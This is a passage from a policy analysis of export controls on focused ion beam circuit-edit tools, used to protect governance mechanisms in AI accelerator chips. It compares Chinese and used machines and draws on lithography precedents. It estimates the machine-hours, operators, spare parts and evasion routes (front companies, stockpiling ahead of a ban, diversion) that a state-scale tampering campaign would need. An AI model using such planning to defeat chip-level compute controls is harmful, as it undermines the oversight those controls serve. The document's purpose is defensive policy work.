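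A mass attack needs far more machine time than shared centres can offer. If each centre could spare 1,000 hours a year on one suitable machine, defeating 100,000 chips in a year at 10 hours each would take 1,000 centres. Sending thousands of expensive accelerators to university staff would also make the project hard to keep secret. The state could order the universities to hand over their machines, but it would lose the research done on them.

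### Tools needed and tools in place

In the worked example, defeating 100,000 chips in a year takes 167 dual-beam machines running 6,000 hours each, or 1 million hours in total. That many machines would be between 10% and 42% of the estimated Chinese stock. Most owners probably run their machines for much less than 6,000 hours a year. At 2,000 hours, about one working shift, the whole Chinese stock provides between 0.8 million and 3.4 million hours, all of which the owners presumably want for their own work. A determined state could get the 1 million hours by adding night shifts, but other users would notice.

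If the edits require machines built for the purpose, the same attack becomes much harder. The table shows how quickly the burden grows, assuming that every attempt succeeds and each machine runs 6,000 hours a year.

| Attack | Tool-hours | Machines needed to finish in a year | Time on 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips at 10 hours each | 10,000 | 2 | 1 month |
| 10,000 chips at 10 hours each | 100,000 | 17 | 10 months |
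| 10,000 chips at 100 hours each | 1,000,000 | 167 | More than 8 years |
| 100,000 chips at 10 hours each | 1,000,000 | 167 | More than 8 years |

A small, slow attack is therefore limited by skill and by the value of the chips it ruins. No export control could stop an attacker from getting two machines in a country that has hundreds. A mass attack is limited by machine time, so a control on new circuit-edit tools could matter if the chip's design makes the attacker repeat the work on each chip. The attack in the third row is roughly the size of the covert project Petrie considers.

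The objection about the installed base is strong against a control that aims to stop every attack or that covers dual-beam tools in general, but weaker against a control on the best circuit-edit machines that aims to keep attacks small. How much weaker depends on a number that nobody has published.

### Condition, free hours and skill

A count of machines includes those that are broken, worn out or waiting for parts. The Fujian specification requires an ion source to last at least 1,000 hours. At that rate, a million tool-hours would use up about 1,000 sources, and a laboratory that did this work in a year on 167 machines would replace each machine's source about six times. Controls on consumables are therefore more promising against a mass attack than a small one. *国产场发射扫描电镜的维护与规范化管理*, a study of a Chinese-made SEM at a university, found that regular maintenance shortened the time the instrument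 was out of service.

Equipment lists do not show how many hours each tool is free. Jiang, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe in *扫描电子显微镜开放管理策略与利用率提升实践* how their institute in Ningbo relieved pressure on a busy SEM by introducing online booking and training researchers to run the microscope themselves. A state could gain some machine time in the same way, without importing anything. But mistakes do far more damage in circuit edit than in imaging, and a beginner practising on accelerators could destroy many of them.

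If one operator works 1,800 hours a year and runs one machine at a time, a million tool-hours would require more than 550 operators able to edit circuits on leading-edge chips. Automation could cut that number, since every chip of the same design needs the same edit, but variations in the thickness of the remaining silicon would still need human attention. Foreign toolmakers provide some of the training. Thermo Fisher Scientific runs hands-on courses at its Shanghai laboratory and also teaches customers remotely. Chinese chip companies have also trained their own engineers for years, but equipment lists don't show how many of them could do this work.

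## Where buyers could turn if new imports stopped

A Chinese laboratory that could no longer import new ion-beam machines could buy used ones from dealers or new ones from Chinese makers. Either would probably be good enough for the coarser parts of an AI accelerator. There is no public sign that dealers or Chinese makers offer a machine proven on the densest wiring of a 5 nm chip, so a control might still delay attacks that require editing that wiring.

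### Used machines

Dealers openly sell used dual-beam tools, many of them from FEI's Helios line. CAE Online's *Used FEI Helios NanoLab 400 #9285570 for sale* describes a 2007 machine that has already been sold. It came with four gas systems, one for depositing platinum, one for depositing insulator, and two for chemically assisted etching. Circuit edit requires much the same set. The sale did not include the needle for lifting out TEM samples, but an attacker doesn't need one to edit a chip in place.

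CAE Online's *Used FEI Helios NanoLab 450S #9363521 for sale* lists a later model whose electron beam resolves 0.8 nanometres. The machine accepts chips still in their packages and samples up to 80 millimetres across. The dealer gives two figures for the ion beam's resolution, 2.5 and 4.5 nanometres, probably because they were measured in different ways.

Refurbishers can bring these machines close to their original performance. The machine in Moov's listing *THERMOFISHER SCIENTIFIC / FEI / PHILIPS HELIOS NANOLAB 600* has a new ion source, new electrodes around it and one new detector. Bridge Tronic's listing *Thermo Fisher Scientific / FEI Helios 600 Dual Beam Electron Microscope* is for the same model and includes recent test images at 0.9-nanometre resolution.

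Much newer tools reach the market too. Moov has offered a 2021 Helios 5 that was still installed at its owner's site but idle. This model makes its ion beam from a gas plasma instead of liquid gallium. Plasma beams remove material faster but generally cut less finely, so the tool would be more useful to an attacker for thinning the silicon than for the final cut.

None of these dealers publishes prices, so comparing their machines with new ones requires assumptions. Suppose a used dual-beam tool costs $500,000, compared with the $1 million to $2 million assumed earlier for a new one. If upkeep costs $100,000 a year and the machine runs 4,000 hours a year for three years, an hour costs about $67, excluding staff. If an export control tripled the purchase price, an hour would cost $150. The purchase price would have to rise more than fivefold for an hour to cost the $250 used in the worked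 example.

Rental prices support that $250 figure. The University of Florida's *FIB/SEM - FEI Helios NanoLab 600i dual beam* lists a rate of $265.70 an hour for outside companies, plus $55 for staff time. The university's own researchers pay $69 an hour for the same machine, which is an older model.

Supply would limit a large buyer more than price would. If the world has 2,400 to 5,100 dual-beam tools, owners part with a tenth of them each year, and dealers resell a third of those, 80 to 170 come up for sale annually. To get the 167 machines in the worked example, an attacker would have to buy every resold tool in the world for one to two years. Prices would jump, and dealers would talk about the purchases. An attacker who needed only two machines could buy them without being noticed.

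### How used sales are licensed

Export rules generally treat a used machine like a new one. An American dealer can therefore sell a used FIB to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence, but would need one if the Commerce Department moved FIBs to a stricter entry. American rules also still apply to American-made goods after export, so an owner in Malaysia could need American permission to sell an American-made FIB to China.

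Many machines from American companies were not made in America. Westlake University records that its Helios 5 UX, bought in January 2023, was made in the Czech Republic, and its plasma model was made there too. American rules would cover a Czech-built machine resold from a third country only if it contained enough American parts or a foreign direct product rule applied to it. A control on used machines would therefore need help from the countries where the machines are now, some of which have no reason to take part.

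Enforcement would be hard even where the law was clear. A sale within one country needs no export licence, so a front company posing as a small materials laboratory could buy a machine locally and ship it abroad later. The toolmaker might be the first to find out, if it received a request for a part or a repair from an unexpected address. It could report the request, but a buyer who had planned ahead would not send one.

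### What a used machine needs to keep working

A gallium ion source is a needle coated with liquid gallium. A strong electric field pulls the gallium at the tip into a sharp cone, and ions fly off the point. Contamination gradually makes the beam unstable, so the operator heats the source from time to time to restore it. The operator has to replace the source when the gallium eventually runs low.

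In one version of its purchasing specification, Fujian University of Technology asked for sources that last at least 1,000 hours and run for at least 72 hours between reheatings. In another, it asked for a life of 1,500 hours. A machine running 6,000 hours a year would use four to six such sources a year, so twenty machines would use 240 to 360 in three years. The sources are small enough that a laboratory could store that many in a cupboard. China also refines nearly all the world's gallium, but making a good source takes far more than the metal.

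Other parts, such as electron emitters, detectors, high-voltage supplies and circuit boards, are harder to stockpile because nobody knows which will fail. Stripping one machine to repair another works best when both are the same model, so a mixed collection bought from dealers would offer fewer matching parts.

Old machines depend little on the maker's software updates. The 2008 machine in CAE Online's *Used FEI Helios NanoLab 400 #9363526 for sale* still runs on Windows XP, and Moov's refurbished Helios 600 runs on Windows 7. Their owners need a spare computer and a working copy of the control program. New models rely on software for much more of their work. Hitachi High-Tech's *Focused Ion and Electron Beam System Ethos NX5000 Series* describes a dual-beam tool that follows customers' own scripts for cutting and imaging. Such scripts would help someone make the same edit on 10,000 chips,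 so withholding software keys would hinder a mass attack more than a small one.

Well-kept machines last a long time. *Focused Ion Beam / Scanning Electron Microscope (FIB-SEM)*, an equipment page from OIST, a graduate university in Okinawa, lists a Helios installed in 2011. The Strata 235 that Zonenberg and colleagues used was about twenty years old. But those laboratories could buy parts and service, which an embargoed laboratory could not do openly.

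As a rough estimate, if China's 400 to 1,700 dual-beam tools got no foreign parts or service, and a tenth of those still working failed for good each year, about 240 to 1,000 would still work after five years. If a fifth failed each year, 130 to 560 would be left, which is still more than enough for a small attack and possibly enough for one on 100,000 chips. Circuit-edit machines suited to 5 nm chips are much scarcer. If China has 40, between 13 and 24 would remain after five years at the same failure rates.

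### Chinese makers

The strongest Chinese competitor is CIQTEK, a Hefei company that grew out of the University of Science and Technology of China. Its February brochure (CIQTEK, 2026) lists two basic SEMs, three sharper ones, a high-speed model, a dual-beam tool called the DB500 and a TEM. Peking University's *CIQTEK*, a profile of the company for an October 2026 conference, adds a newer dual-beam tool, the DB550. On 18 October the company launched a more powerful TEM and declared it ready for volume delivery, 吴 (2026) reports in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

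The HEM6000 high-speed SEM is the Chinese product closest to the chip-mapping microscopes that Western governments have controlled since 2024. Its name and purpose are not enough to show that it meets the seven conditions in the US export-control entry. If it met them, those controls would already be less effective.

Other Chinese companies also make SEMs. KYKY in Beijing, an offshoot of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has done so for decades. Peking University's *Yidon Technologies* describes a firm that an academy institute in Suzhou helped set up in April 2022. The firm launched its first field-emission SEM, which has a sharper electron source, in 2023. Skilled founders with state research money can evidently build a working SEM quickly. An ion-beam machine for circuit edit is harder to make, because it also needs an ion column, reactive gases and a way to find a target through silicon.

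CIQTEK has 22% of the market for SEMs and 7% for dual-beam tools, the highest shares of any Chinese brand, according to 中财网's *国仪公司-U电镜放量+出口管制加码 国产替代加速兑现* (2026), a summary of a stockbroker's note. These are probably shares of all sales in China, which is how 中财网 worded them in July. The summary's wording could also mean shares of Chinese-made machines only, but then 7% could be the highest share in dual-beam tools only if there were at least 15 Chinese makers, and there is no sign of that many.

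CIQTEK's 22% share is probably a share of machines sold rather than money spent. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 404 million yuan, up 53% on a year earlier, so it earned about 263 million in the same months of 2025. Even if its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 matched those nine months, microscopes, at 56% of revenue, would have brought in about 300 million yuan that year. A 22% share of the 1.8 billion yuan that 观研报告网 reports for SEM tenders in 2025 would be almost 400 million. CIQTEK therefore seems to be strongest in cheaper SEMs, which matter least to an attacker.

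CIQTEK's dual-beam business is small. If each machine costs $1 million to $2 million, GII's sales forecast implies that Chinese customers bought 50 to 100 dual-beam tools in 2024. A 7% share would be three to seven machines a year, perhaps a few more if CIQTEK charges less than its rivals. At that rate, supplying the 167 machines in the worked example would take more than 20 years. The company could presumably expand if the state placed a large order, but training people to build and adjust ion columns takes time.

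### Imported parts

Nobody has published a list of the foreign parts in CIQTEK's dual-beam tools. 吴 reports that Chinese TEM users have long depended heavily on foreign suppliers for instruments, key parts, repairs and software, but that CIQTEK developed its new TEM itself, from the core modules to the control software. He wrote at the product's launch and quotes the company's chairman, so users or someone who has opened the machine still need to confirm his account of the company's independence.

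A company can design its own microscope and still buy the electron emitter, vacuum pumps or high-voltage electronics abroad. If CIQTEK does this, a control on complete machines would not affect its supply of parts, but one that covered components could slow its production for a while. Vacuum pumps and power supplies would be hard to control because they have many ordinary uses, but ion sources and electron emitters come from fewer suppliers. Governments could find out which parts matter by buying a CIQTEK DB550 and taking it apart.

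### Comparing the machines

The published figures for Chinese dual-beam tools are close to those of established Western models.

| Machine | Electron-beam resolution at 15 kV | Ion-beam resolution | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermo Fisher Helios 5 UX, bought 2023 | 0.6 nm | 2.5 nm | Westlake University |
| Zeiss Crossbeam 350, bought 2022 | Under 0.9 nm | 3.0 nm | Westlake University |
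| Zeiss Auriga, an older model | 1 nm | 3 nm | NIST |
| FEI Helios 450S, used | 0.8 nm | 2.5 or 4.5 nm | CAE Online |
| FEI Helios 600, refurbished | 0.9 nm | Not given | Bridge Tronic |
| CIQTEK DB550 | 0.9 nm (voltage not given) | 3 nm | SciMed |

The figures for the DB550 come from a distributor's product page, SciMed's *CIQTEK FIB-SEM DB550*, and we found no independent test of the machine. The listed resolution matches that of a Zeiss model that a leading Chinese university bought in 2022 and is slightly worse than that of Thermo Fisher's. It also matches that of a refurbished Helios 600, whose design dates from the 2000s. Resolution has improved so little since then that matching it does not prove a maker has caught up in other ways.

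NIST, the American measurement institute, reports in *Dual Beam Focused Ion Beam / Scanning Electron Microscope (FIB/SEM)* that its Auriga machine, which has a 3-nanometre ion beam, can cut and deposit objects at around the 10-nanometre level. On a 5 nm chip, the densest wires and the gaps between them are each roughly 15 nanometres wide. A cut has to cross the whole wire and stop within the gap. A good operator on a stable machine might manage it, but a drift of 10 nanometres during the cut could ruin the chip.

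Two specifications from Fujian University of Technology suggest how buyers see the difference. One requires a resolution of 0.6 nanometres with the electron beam at 15 kV and 2.5 with the ion beam, which would exclude the DB550. The other requires 0.9 and 3, which the DB550 meets on paper. A university that studies ceramics and metals can accept the looser specification with little loss, but a laboratory that edits the finest wires probably cannot.

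CIQTEK has announced that the DB550 prepared TEM samples from a 5 nm chip with the transistors intact and no damaged surface layer. An undamaged surface would be surprising, since ion beams normally leave a thin layer of disordered silicon. If the rest is true, the machine can cut close to 5 nm features without destroying them. But preparing these thin slices destroys the chip, whereas a circuit edit must leave it working.

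The DB550 has some of the equipment for circuit edit. CIQTEK's *fib sem microscopy* describes a gas injection system and a built-in needle for handling samples. It does not establish how narrow a wire the machine can deposit, and it does not mention an infrared camera for finding a target through the back of the chip.

The leading makers are also improving their tools. NIST's *NanoFab Tool* describes a Thermo Fisher model that prepares TEM samples automatically and has an electron-image resolution below one nanometre even at 1 kV, where resolution is usually worse. Low voltage is useful because faster electrons go deeper into a chip and obscure its surface detail. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Helios MX1 PFIB-SEM* is an automated plasma tool that takes whole 300-millimetre wafers. It is meant for chip factories, and an attacker would have little use for its wafer handler.

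CIQTEK has customers outside China, which is some evidence that its machines are at least serviceable. CIQTEK reports that a microscopy centre in South Korea runs a DB550, and JH Technologies' *DB550 FIB-SEM (Focused Ion Beam SEM)* advertises the machine to American customers for finding faults in chips. BestScope's *BDB-500 Focused Ion Beam Scanning Electron Microscope* appears to be the earlier DB500 under another brand, with an ion source that users can change quickly. These are sellers' accounts and give no failure rates. Still, a laboratory in Russia or Iran, which American makers cannot supply, could ask for a Chinese machine.

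### Whether a control would speed up its own replacement

If China could no longer import these machines, CIQTEK would gain customers who now prefer foreign ones. Foreign makers still compete hard for those customers. Westlake's plasma dual-beam tool left the factory in October 2024, after the United States had controlled mapping microscopes, and Tescan's *National CEMS Conference 2025* describes the Czech company promoting its technology to more than 2,000 specialists at a Chinese conference in September 2025. If those makers withdrew, Chinese buyers would have to accept local machines despite their faults. CIQTEK would earn revenue and, more importantly, get the feedback from demanding users that a toolmaker needs to improve.

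According to the broker's note that 中财网 summarises, existing Japanese and American restrictions on SEMs for chips have likewise made Chinese customers more eager to buy local ones. The broker has an interest in that explanation because it is recommending the shares, and the growth had other causes as well. CIQTEK's shares began trading on 11 August 2026, amid what the *China Securities Journal* describes as a wave of listings by Chinese quantum technology companies. The offering raised 723 million yuan (about $100 million) after costs, according to 中财网, for microscope production and a quantum technology network. A control on ion beams would add to a push for Chinese-made equipment that is already funded.

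Funding alone does not guarantee that Chinese suppliers can quickly replace imports. 周 and 李 (2026), analysts at a Chinese broker, estimate that the Chinese-made share of chipmaking equipment in China rose only from 13% in 2017 to 20% in 2024, while state support was strong and foreign controls were tightening. They expect 22% in 2025. They put the share below 25% for inspection and measurement tools, the category closest to failure-analysis equipment.

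Market shares can't reliably predict when Chinese makers of dual-beam tools would catch up. If their share started at 7% and rose one percentage point a year, as the Chinese share of chipmaking equipment did from 2017 to 2024, they would need 43 years to reach half the market. If they grew 53% a year, as CIQTEK recently has, in a market growing 4% a year, they would need about five. Share would also be a poor measure of capability after a ban, because a Chinese maker with no foreign rivals could have the whole market and still sell machines that fail at 5 nm.

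### How many years a control might buy

A Chinese maker could probably already supply machines for work on wide upper wires or a 40 nm companion chip, so a control would gain almost nothing there. Supplying a few dozen machines that reliably edit the densest wires might take four to nine years: two to four to build a dedicated circuit-edit machine starting from today's DB550, one to three to make it reliable, and one or two more to produce enough of them. These durations are guesses, informed by how quickly Yidon and CIQTEK brought out simpler instruments.

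A control that began in January 2027 would then remain effective until sometime between 2031 and 2036. If the Huizenga amendment's stronger mechanisms arrive around the end of 2030, the control would protect chips with those mechanisms for zero to five years.

Delaying the ban until the end of 2030 could slow Chinese makers' work on such a machine, but it would also give the state four years to buy the best foreign machines and train people to use them. If the makers worked at half speed without the pressure of a ban, they would have done two years' worth of the work by then and have two to seven years left.

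| Start of the control | Chinese circuit-edit machines available | Protection after the end of 2030 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 2031–2036 | 0–5 years | Chinese makers begin the work earlier |
| End of 2030 | End of 2032–end of 2037 | 2–7 years | Buyers can stock up on the latest foreign machines |

A small stockpile would cancel much of the advantage of imposing the control later. Over four years, a large chipmaker could quietly buy the 17 machines needed to attack 10,000 chips in one year. Imposing the control early would give up surprise and let buyers start adapting before there is much to protect. A government might reduce both problems by quietly tracking orders for circuit-edit machines now and restricting the machines once the design of governed chips is settled.

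During the years of protection, attackers could still use their old machines and buy used ones. The control would help mostly by lowering their success rate on the finest wires, which sharply raised the attacker's cost in the worked example. It would help more if later accelerators had even finer wires, but it would not help if attackers had an easier route through an upper wire or a companion chip.

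JH Technologies sells the DB550 in the United States, so the laboratory that Commerce might hire to attack sample chips could use one in its tests. Repeating the tests every year or two would show how fast the Chinese machines were catching up.

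## What earlier export controls achieved and cost

Earlier export controls on specialised machines are the closest evidence on whether a control on failure-analysis tools would work. The best-documented case is lithography, the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The United States and its allies have kept the newest lithography machines out of China, but Chinese factories continued to buy the previous generation and now use it to make the kind of chips American officials hoped to keep them from producing.

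### Two generations of lithography machine

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and cost $150 million to $400 million each. In July 2019 President Trump persuaded the Dutch government to block their sale to Chinese companies. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told a House subcommittee that many people consider the block the most important obstacle to leading-edge chipmaking in China. None of the machines had reached China, so Chinese engineers had none to copy, repair or divert. A Chinese rival would have to match the €6 billion and 17 years of research that ASML needed, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

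Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, the previous generation, use light of a longer wavelength and a layer of water under the lens. Factories can still make finer features with them by exposing the most critical layers two to four times, which engineers call multi-patterning. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022 without any EUV machines. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of its chips work. If the extra cost is per wafer and 60% of TSMC's chips work, a working SMIC chip costs four to five times as much as a working TSMC chip.

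Chinese companies accepted the higher cost per working chip that came with low yields because they had no better source of chips. A state laboratory without the best ion-beam machines would likewise face a higher cost per unlocked chip, because fewer of its attempts would succeed, and it might well accept that cost too.

The controls seem to have limited the number of chips China makes. IAPS expects Chinese companies to make only 1% to 2% as many AI chips as American companies in 2026 and attributes much of the gap to the equipment controls, though how much they contributed is uncertain. The American Enterprise Institute paper estimates that the immersion machines Chinese buyers acquired in 2024 alone could process several million 7 nm wafers, far more than Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, needs. Something other than the number of machines must therefore be limiting output, and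 the paper identifies memory and packaging as bottlenecks. Similarly, a count of China's ion-beam machines gives only the most work they could do, and an attacker short of skilled operators would do much less.

In September 2022, a month before the main American rule, Bresnick and Sher predicted in ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* that restricting older equipment would hurt American firms and might not hurt Chinese ones much. American toolmakers did lose business. The gap in AI chip output counts against the prediction about Chinese firms, although nobody can say how many chips China would have made without the controls.

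### Buying ahead of a ban

Washington restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, but the Dutch government did not extend its own controls to match until September 2024, and Chinese buyers took advantage of the delay. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines suited to multi-patterning in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute paper estimates that about 90 went to China, for $5 billion to $7 billion. ASML's total sales in China that year were nearly $12 billion, more than a third of its revenue.

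Advance notice made this easier. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the time officials take to draft a rule may warn buyers that it is coming. General licences can let some sales continue after the rule takes effect.

A similar delay would undermine a control on circuit-edit FIBs. GII's forecast implied that Chinese customers buy 50 to 100 dual-beam tools a year, so they would buy 100 to 200 in two years at that rate. If 27.5% of those were built for circuit edit, the upper limit estimated earlier, customers would get 28 to 55 circuit-edit machines. An attacker who needs 10 hours per chip can open 10,000 chips in a year with 17 machines. Even 150 days of ordinary purchases could include six to eleven circuit-edit machines, and buyers who knew the ban was coming would order more.

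### Diversion after the sale

The Dutch government lets ASML sell some immersion machines to certain Chinese firms for making older chips. Ball told the subcommittee that the buyers then stockpile the machines or move them to more advanced production lines. According to the American Enterprise Institute paper, SMIC has been testing a machine designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm work. The paper's main recommendation is therefore to judge a tool by what it can do and ignore the buyer's stated purpose. For ion beams, that would mean a technical threshold like the one in ECCN 3B903, since a laboratory that bought a dual-beam tool for work on ceramics could just as easily use it on a chip.

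Buyers have also evaded controls that name them. Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get immersion machines, IAPS reports, and American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to inspect a customer's site. In 2025 Cadence, an American chip-design software company, pleaded guilty to selling its products between 2015 and 2021 to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. If one of China's best-known military universities could keep buying for six years, a laboratory with an unfamiliar name could probably buy a few ion-beam machines.

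Makers have also designed products to fall just under a threshold. After the Commerce Department restricted Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, in October 2022, the company cut the speed of its chip-to-chip link from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department took about a year to restrict the A800 too. A microscope maker could similarly design a product to fall just short of any of the seven conditions in ECCN 3B903.

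### Servicing machines already delivered

Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML's engineers often do this work in China. The MATCH Act, one of the three measures in the draft defence bill, would stop ASML from selling or servicing these machines there. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Because the servicing continues, nobody knows how quickly China's several hundred machines would fail without it.

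The maker of a FIB has less leverage over its customers than ASML has. FIB owners can stockpile ion sources and strip one machine to repair another, which ASML's customers cannot easily do with machines that cost tens of millions of dollars.

Software restrictions have an uneven record too. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted software that would unlock DUV machines for multi-patterning. Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own ways of making 7 nm chips on ASML's older machines. Ion-beam owners might likewise get around withheld software keys, although the Chinese work took a large industry with a strong motive, and a small laboratory might find it harder to write its own software.

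### Disagreement among allies

The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can sell very little of their advanced equipment in China, while Tokyo Electron can sell tools that do the same work. Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, testified that foreign competitors' sales in China jumped after the American controls, so American firms lost revenue and China got the technology anyway. He wants allied governments to match the American rules. If they won't, he would use the foreign direct product rule to extend American controls to their companies.

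The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls before Washington extended its own, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). By the end of the month the Dutch parliament had backed the company, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026). In early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that he would appeal directly to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

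ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the bill would speed up Chinese development of rival machines. Zhang (2026) repeated his argument in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, written for the state-run *Global Times*. ASML and the Chinese government both want the bill to fail, which is a reason to discount the argument, but the growth of CIQTEK suggests it has some merit.

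Much less money is at stake in ion beams. Chinese customers spent about $99 million on dual-beam tools in 2024 if GII's forecast is right, less than a hundredth of what they spent with ASML. Circuit-edit machines would account for at most $27 million of that. Even if the true figures are several times higher, a narrow control would cost Germany, Japan and the Czech Republic little, and their governments might agree to it more readily than the Dutch did to the MATCH Act. A control on all SEMs would cost far more, since Chinese buyers ordered about $250 million of them through tenders in 2025. The makers would also worry about losing other business in China. Thermo Fisher sells a wide range of laboratory equipment there, and customers annoyed about one instrument may buy others from its competitors.

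### Satellites and propellers

Commercial communications satellites are the usual example of a control that helped foreign suppliers. In the late 1990s, investigators concluded that American companies had helped Chinese engineers understand why Chinese rockets were failing. Congress then moved the satellites to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999. Even one controlled American part could bring a foreign satellite under the stricter rules. The European company now called Thales Alenia Space responded by building satellites without such parts, and in 2007 a Chinese rocket launched one, Chinasat 6B.

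American satellite makers lost market share in the same period. It is hard to say how much of the loss the control caused, because the telecoms boom had collapsed and European makers were getting stronger anyway. In January 2013 Congress allowed the president to loosen the rules for most satellites but kept the restrictions on China. If Washington acted alone on ion-beam machines, makers outside the United States could copy the European strategy of avoiding American parts, though replacing every American chip in a microscope would take some redesign.

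During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which barred sales of the most capable computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union. In the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine nevertheless sold four machines for shaping ship propellers to a Leningrad shipyard, which received them in 1982 and 1983. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The export paperwork described a simpler machine that the rules allowed. A man who had worked on the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, and it became a public scandal in 1987. The US Congress later imposed a three-year ban on imports from the companies responsible.

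American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines. Other analysts doubted it, because quieter boats had appeared in the late 1970s, and a spy ring led by the American sailor John Walker had already told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear the older ones. The machines probably helped, but nobody has established how much.

One good milling machine can shape propellers for a whole fleet. Similarly, one or two ion-beam machines would be enough to find a weakness that all governed chips share. A control that stopped 95% of illegal sales would do almost nothing to prevent that attack, but it would matter much more against an attack that needs 167 machines.

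### The microscope control since 2024

ECCN 3B903, the control on chip-mapping microscopes, is the closest precedent by type of instrument. Searches up to December 2026 found no study of its effect on sales, Chinese reverse engineering or the price of a chip map. Chinese buyers ordered nearly the same number of scanning electron microscopes in 2025 as in 2024, but mapping microscopes are a small part of that market and are not reported separately.

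When it issued the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected 800 more submissions from exporters. That figure covers the whole rule, which also added entries for quantum computers, turbine coatings and advanced transistors. The bureau gave no separate figure for microscopes, but it could publish the number of licence applications it has received for microscopes under 3B903. That number would show how many buyers still want American machines, but it would not include those who turned to a Chinese model instead.

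Public comments on the rule contain few complaints about the microscopes. Most of the Semiconductor Industry Association's eight-page comment (2024) covers advanced transistors and the masks that EUV machines use. Its only question about chip mapping is whether the software entry, 3D907, covers programs that extract part of a chip's layout or only those that extract all of it. The answer would matter because an attacker may need the layout of only a small area around the licence check.

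Research universities were more worried about the rule's effects on people than on equipment. In its *Response to Interim Final Rule* (2024), COGR, an association of more than 220 research institutions, said the rule complicated compliance with the limits on sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. COGR also opposed a special licensing policy for quantum research, but it did not mention microscopes.

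The lack of complaint is consistent with the machine having few buyers. Universities would probably object more to a control on FIBs, which many of their laboratories use. If such a control also covered the knowledge needed to run the machines, an American university might need a licence to train a Chinese student on one. The drafter could avoid this by following 3B903, whose linked technology entry covers only development and production.

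### Waiting for a licence

For lawful customers, the main burden is delay. The average time to process an export licence rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Officials also processed nearly 20% fewer applications than in 2023, according to the US-China Business Council (2026), whose members trade with China. Some applications in its survey had waited one to two years, and most of the companies said comparable licences used to take one to three months.

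Surveys of exporters give longer waits than the official average. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, twice the legal benchmark of 90. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, so the 56% represents about 17 companies, and frustrated exporters had more reason to reply. The official figure may also leave out pending applications. Sales to allies have suffered too. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites industry data showing that licences for chips going to countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain took 76 days on average in early 2025.

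None of these figures separates universities or chip factories from other customers. A two-month wait may not matter much to a university buying its first FIB, since large instruments often take longer than that to build. But if a machine that normally runs 6,000 hours a year stands idle for 62 days while its owner waits for a licensed part, the owner loses about 1,000 hours of use, worth $250,000 at $250 an hour. A government that restricted parts would therefore want a quick exemption for allied customers.

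Licensing delays also send customers to other suppliers. Marine Link quotes a businessman who warned that Chinese companies were already making deals with suppliers in China and other countries while American licence applications were pending.

A narrow FIB control would create a manageable workload. If each tool cost $1 million to $2 million, roughly 290 to 580 dual-beam tools were sold worldwide in 2024. At most 80 to 160 of those would be circuit-edit machines, and exceptions for allies would remove many of them. Officials could handle that many applications in a year even with the present backlog. Checking that each buyer was telling the truth would be harder.

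### Retaliation

China has answered American controls with antitrust cases and its own controls on germanium, gallium and rare earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service. FIB makers need gallium, but so little that they could stockpile years of supply. The main pressure would fall on the car, electronics and defence industries.

Pressure from China can lead the United States to drop an export control. In 2025 the Commerce Department told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement that July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies. A control on ion-beam machines could end the same way, and a lapse of a few months might give a state enough time to buy the machines it lacked.

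China eased its retaliation in November 2025, when it suspended its gallium and germanium controls as relations improved, according to DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology publication. But in June 2026 its commerce ministry barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations (Hsiao, 2026, *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*, also in DigiTimes). In February it had put 20 Japanese organisations on a watchlist. It is unclear whether chip controls prompted either step. Japan, home to Hitachi High-Tech and JEOL, would have to weigh the risk of retaliation before restricting microscopes.

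### When controls worked

The EUV ban succeeded because there was only one supplier, its government agreed early, and China had no EUV machines. Supply of DUV machines was nearly as concentrated, but China already had many of them and allied agreement was late and partial, so the controls raised costs without stopping production. The machines' need for frequent servicing could still make those controls stronger. The table compares failure-analysis tools with EUV and DUV machines on supplier concentration, government agreement, installed base and servicing needs.

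| Condition | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines | Circuit-edit FIBs | Imaging SEMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes, ASML only | Mostly, ASML ships about 90% | Partly, a few firms in allied countries | No, many makers, several of them Chinese |
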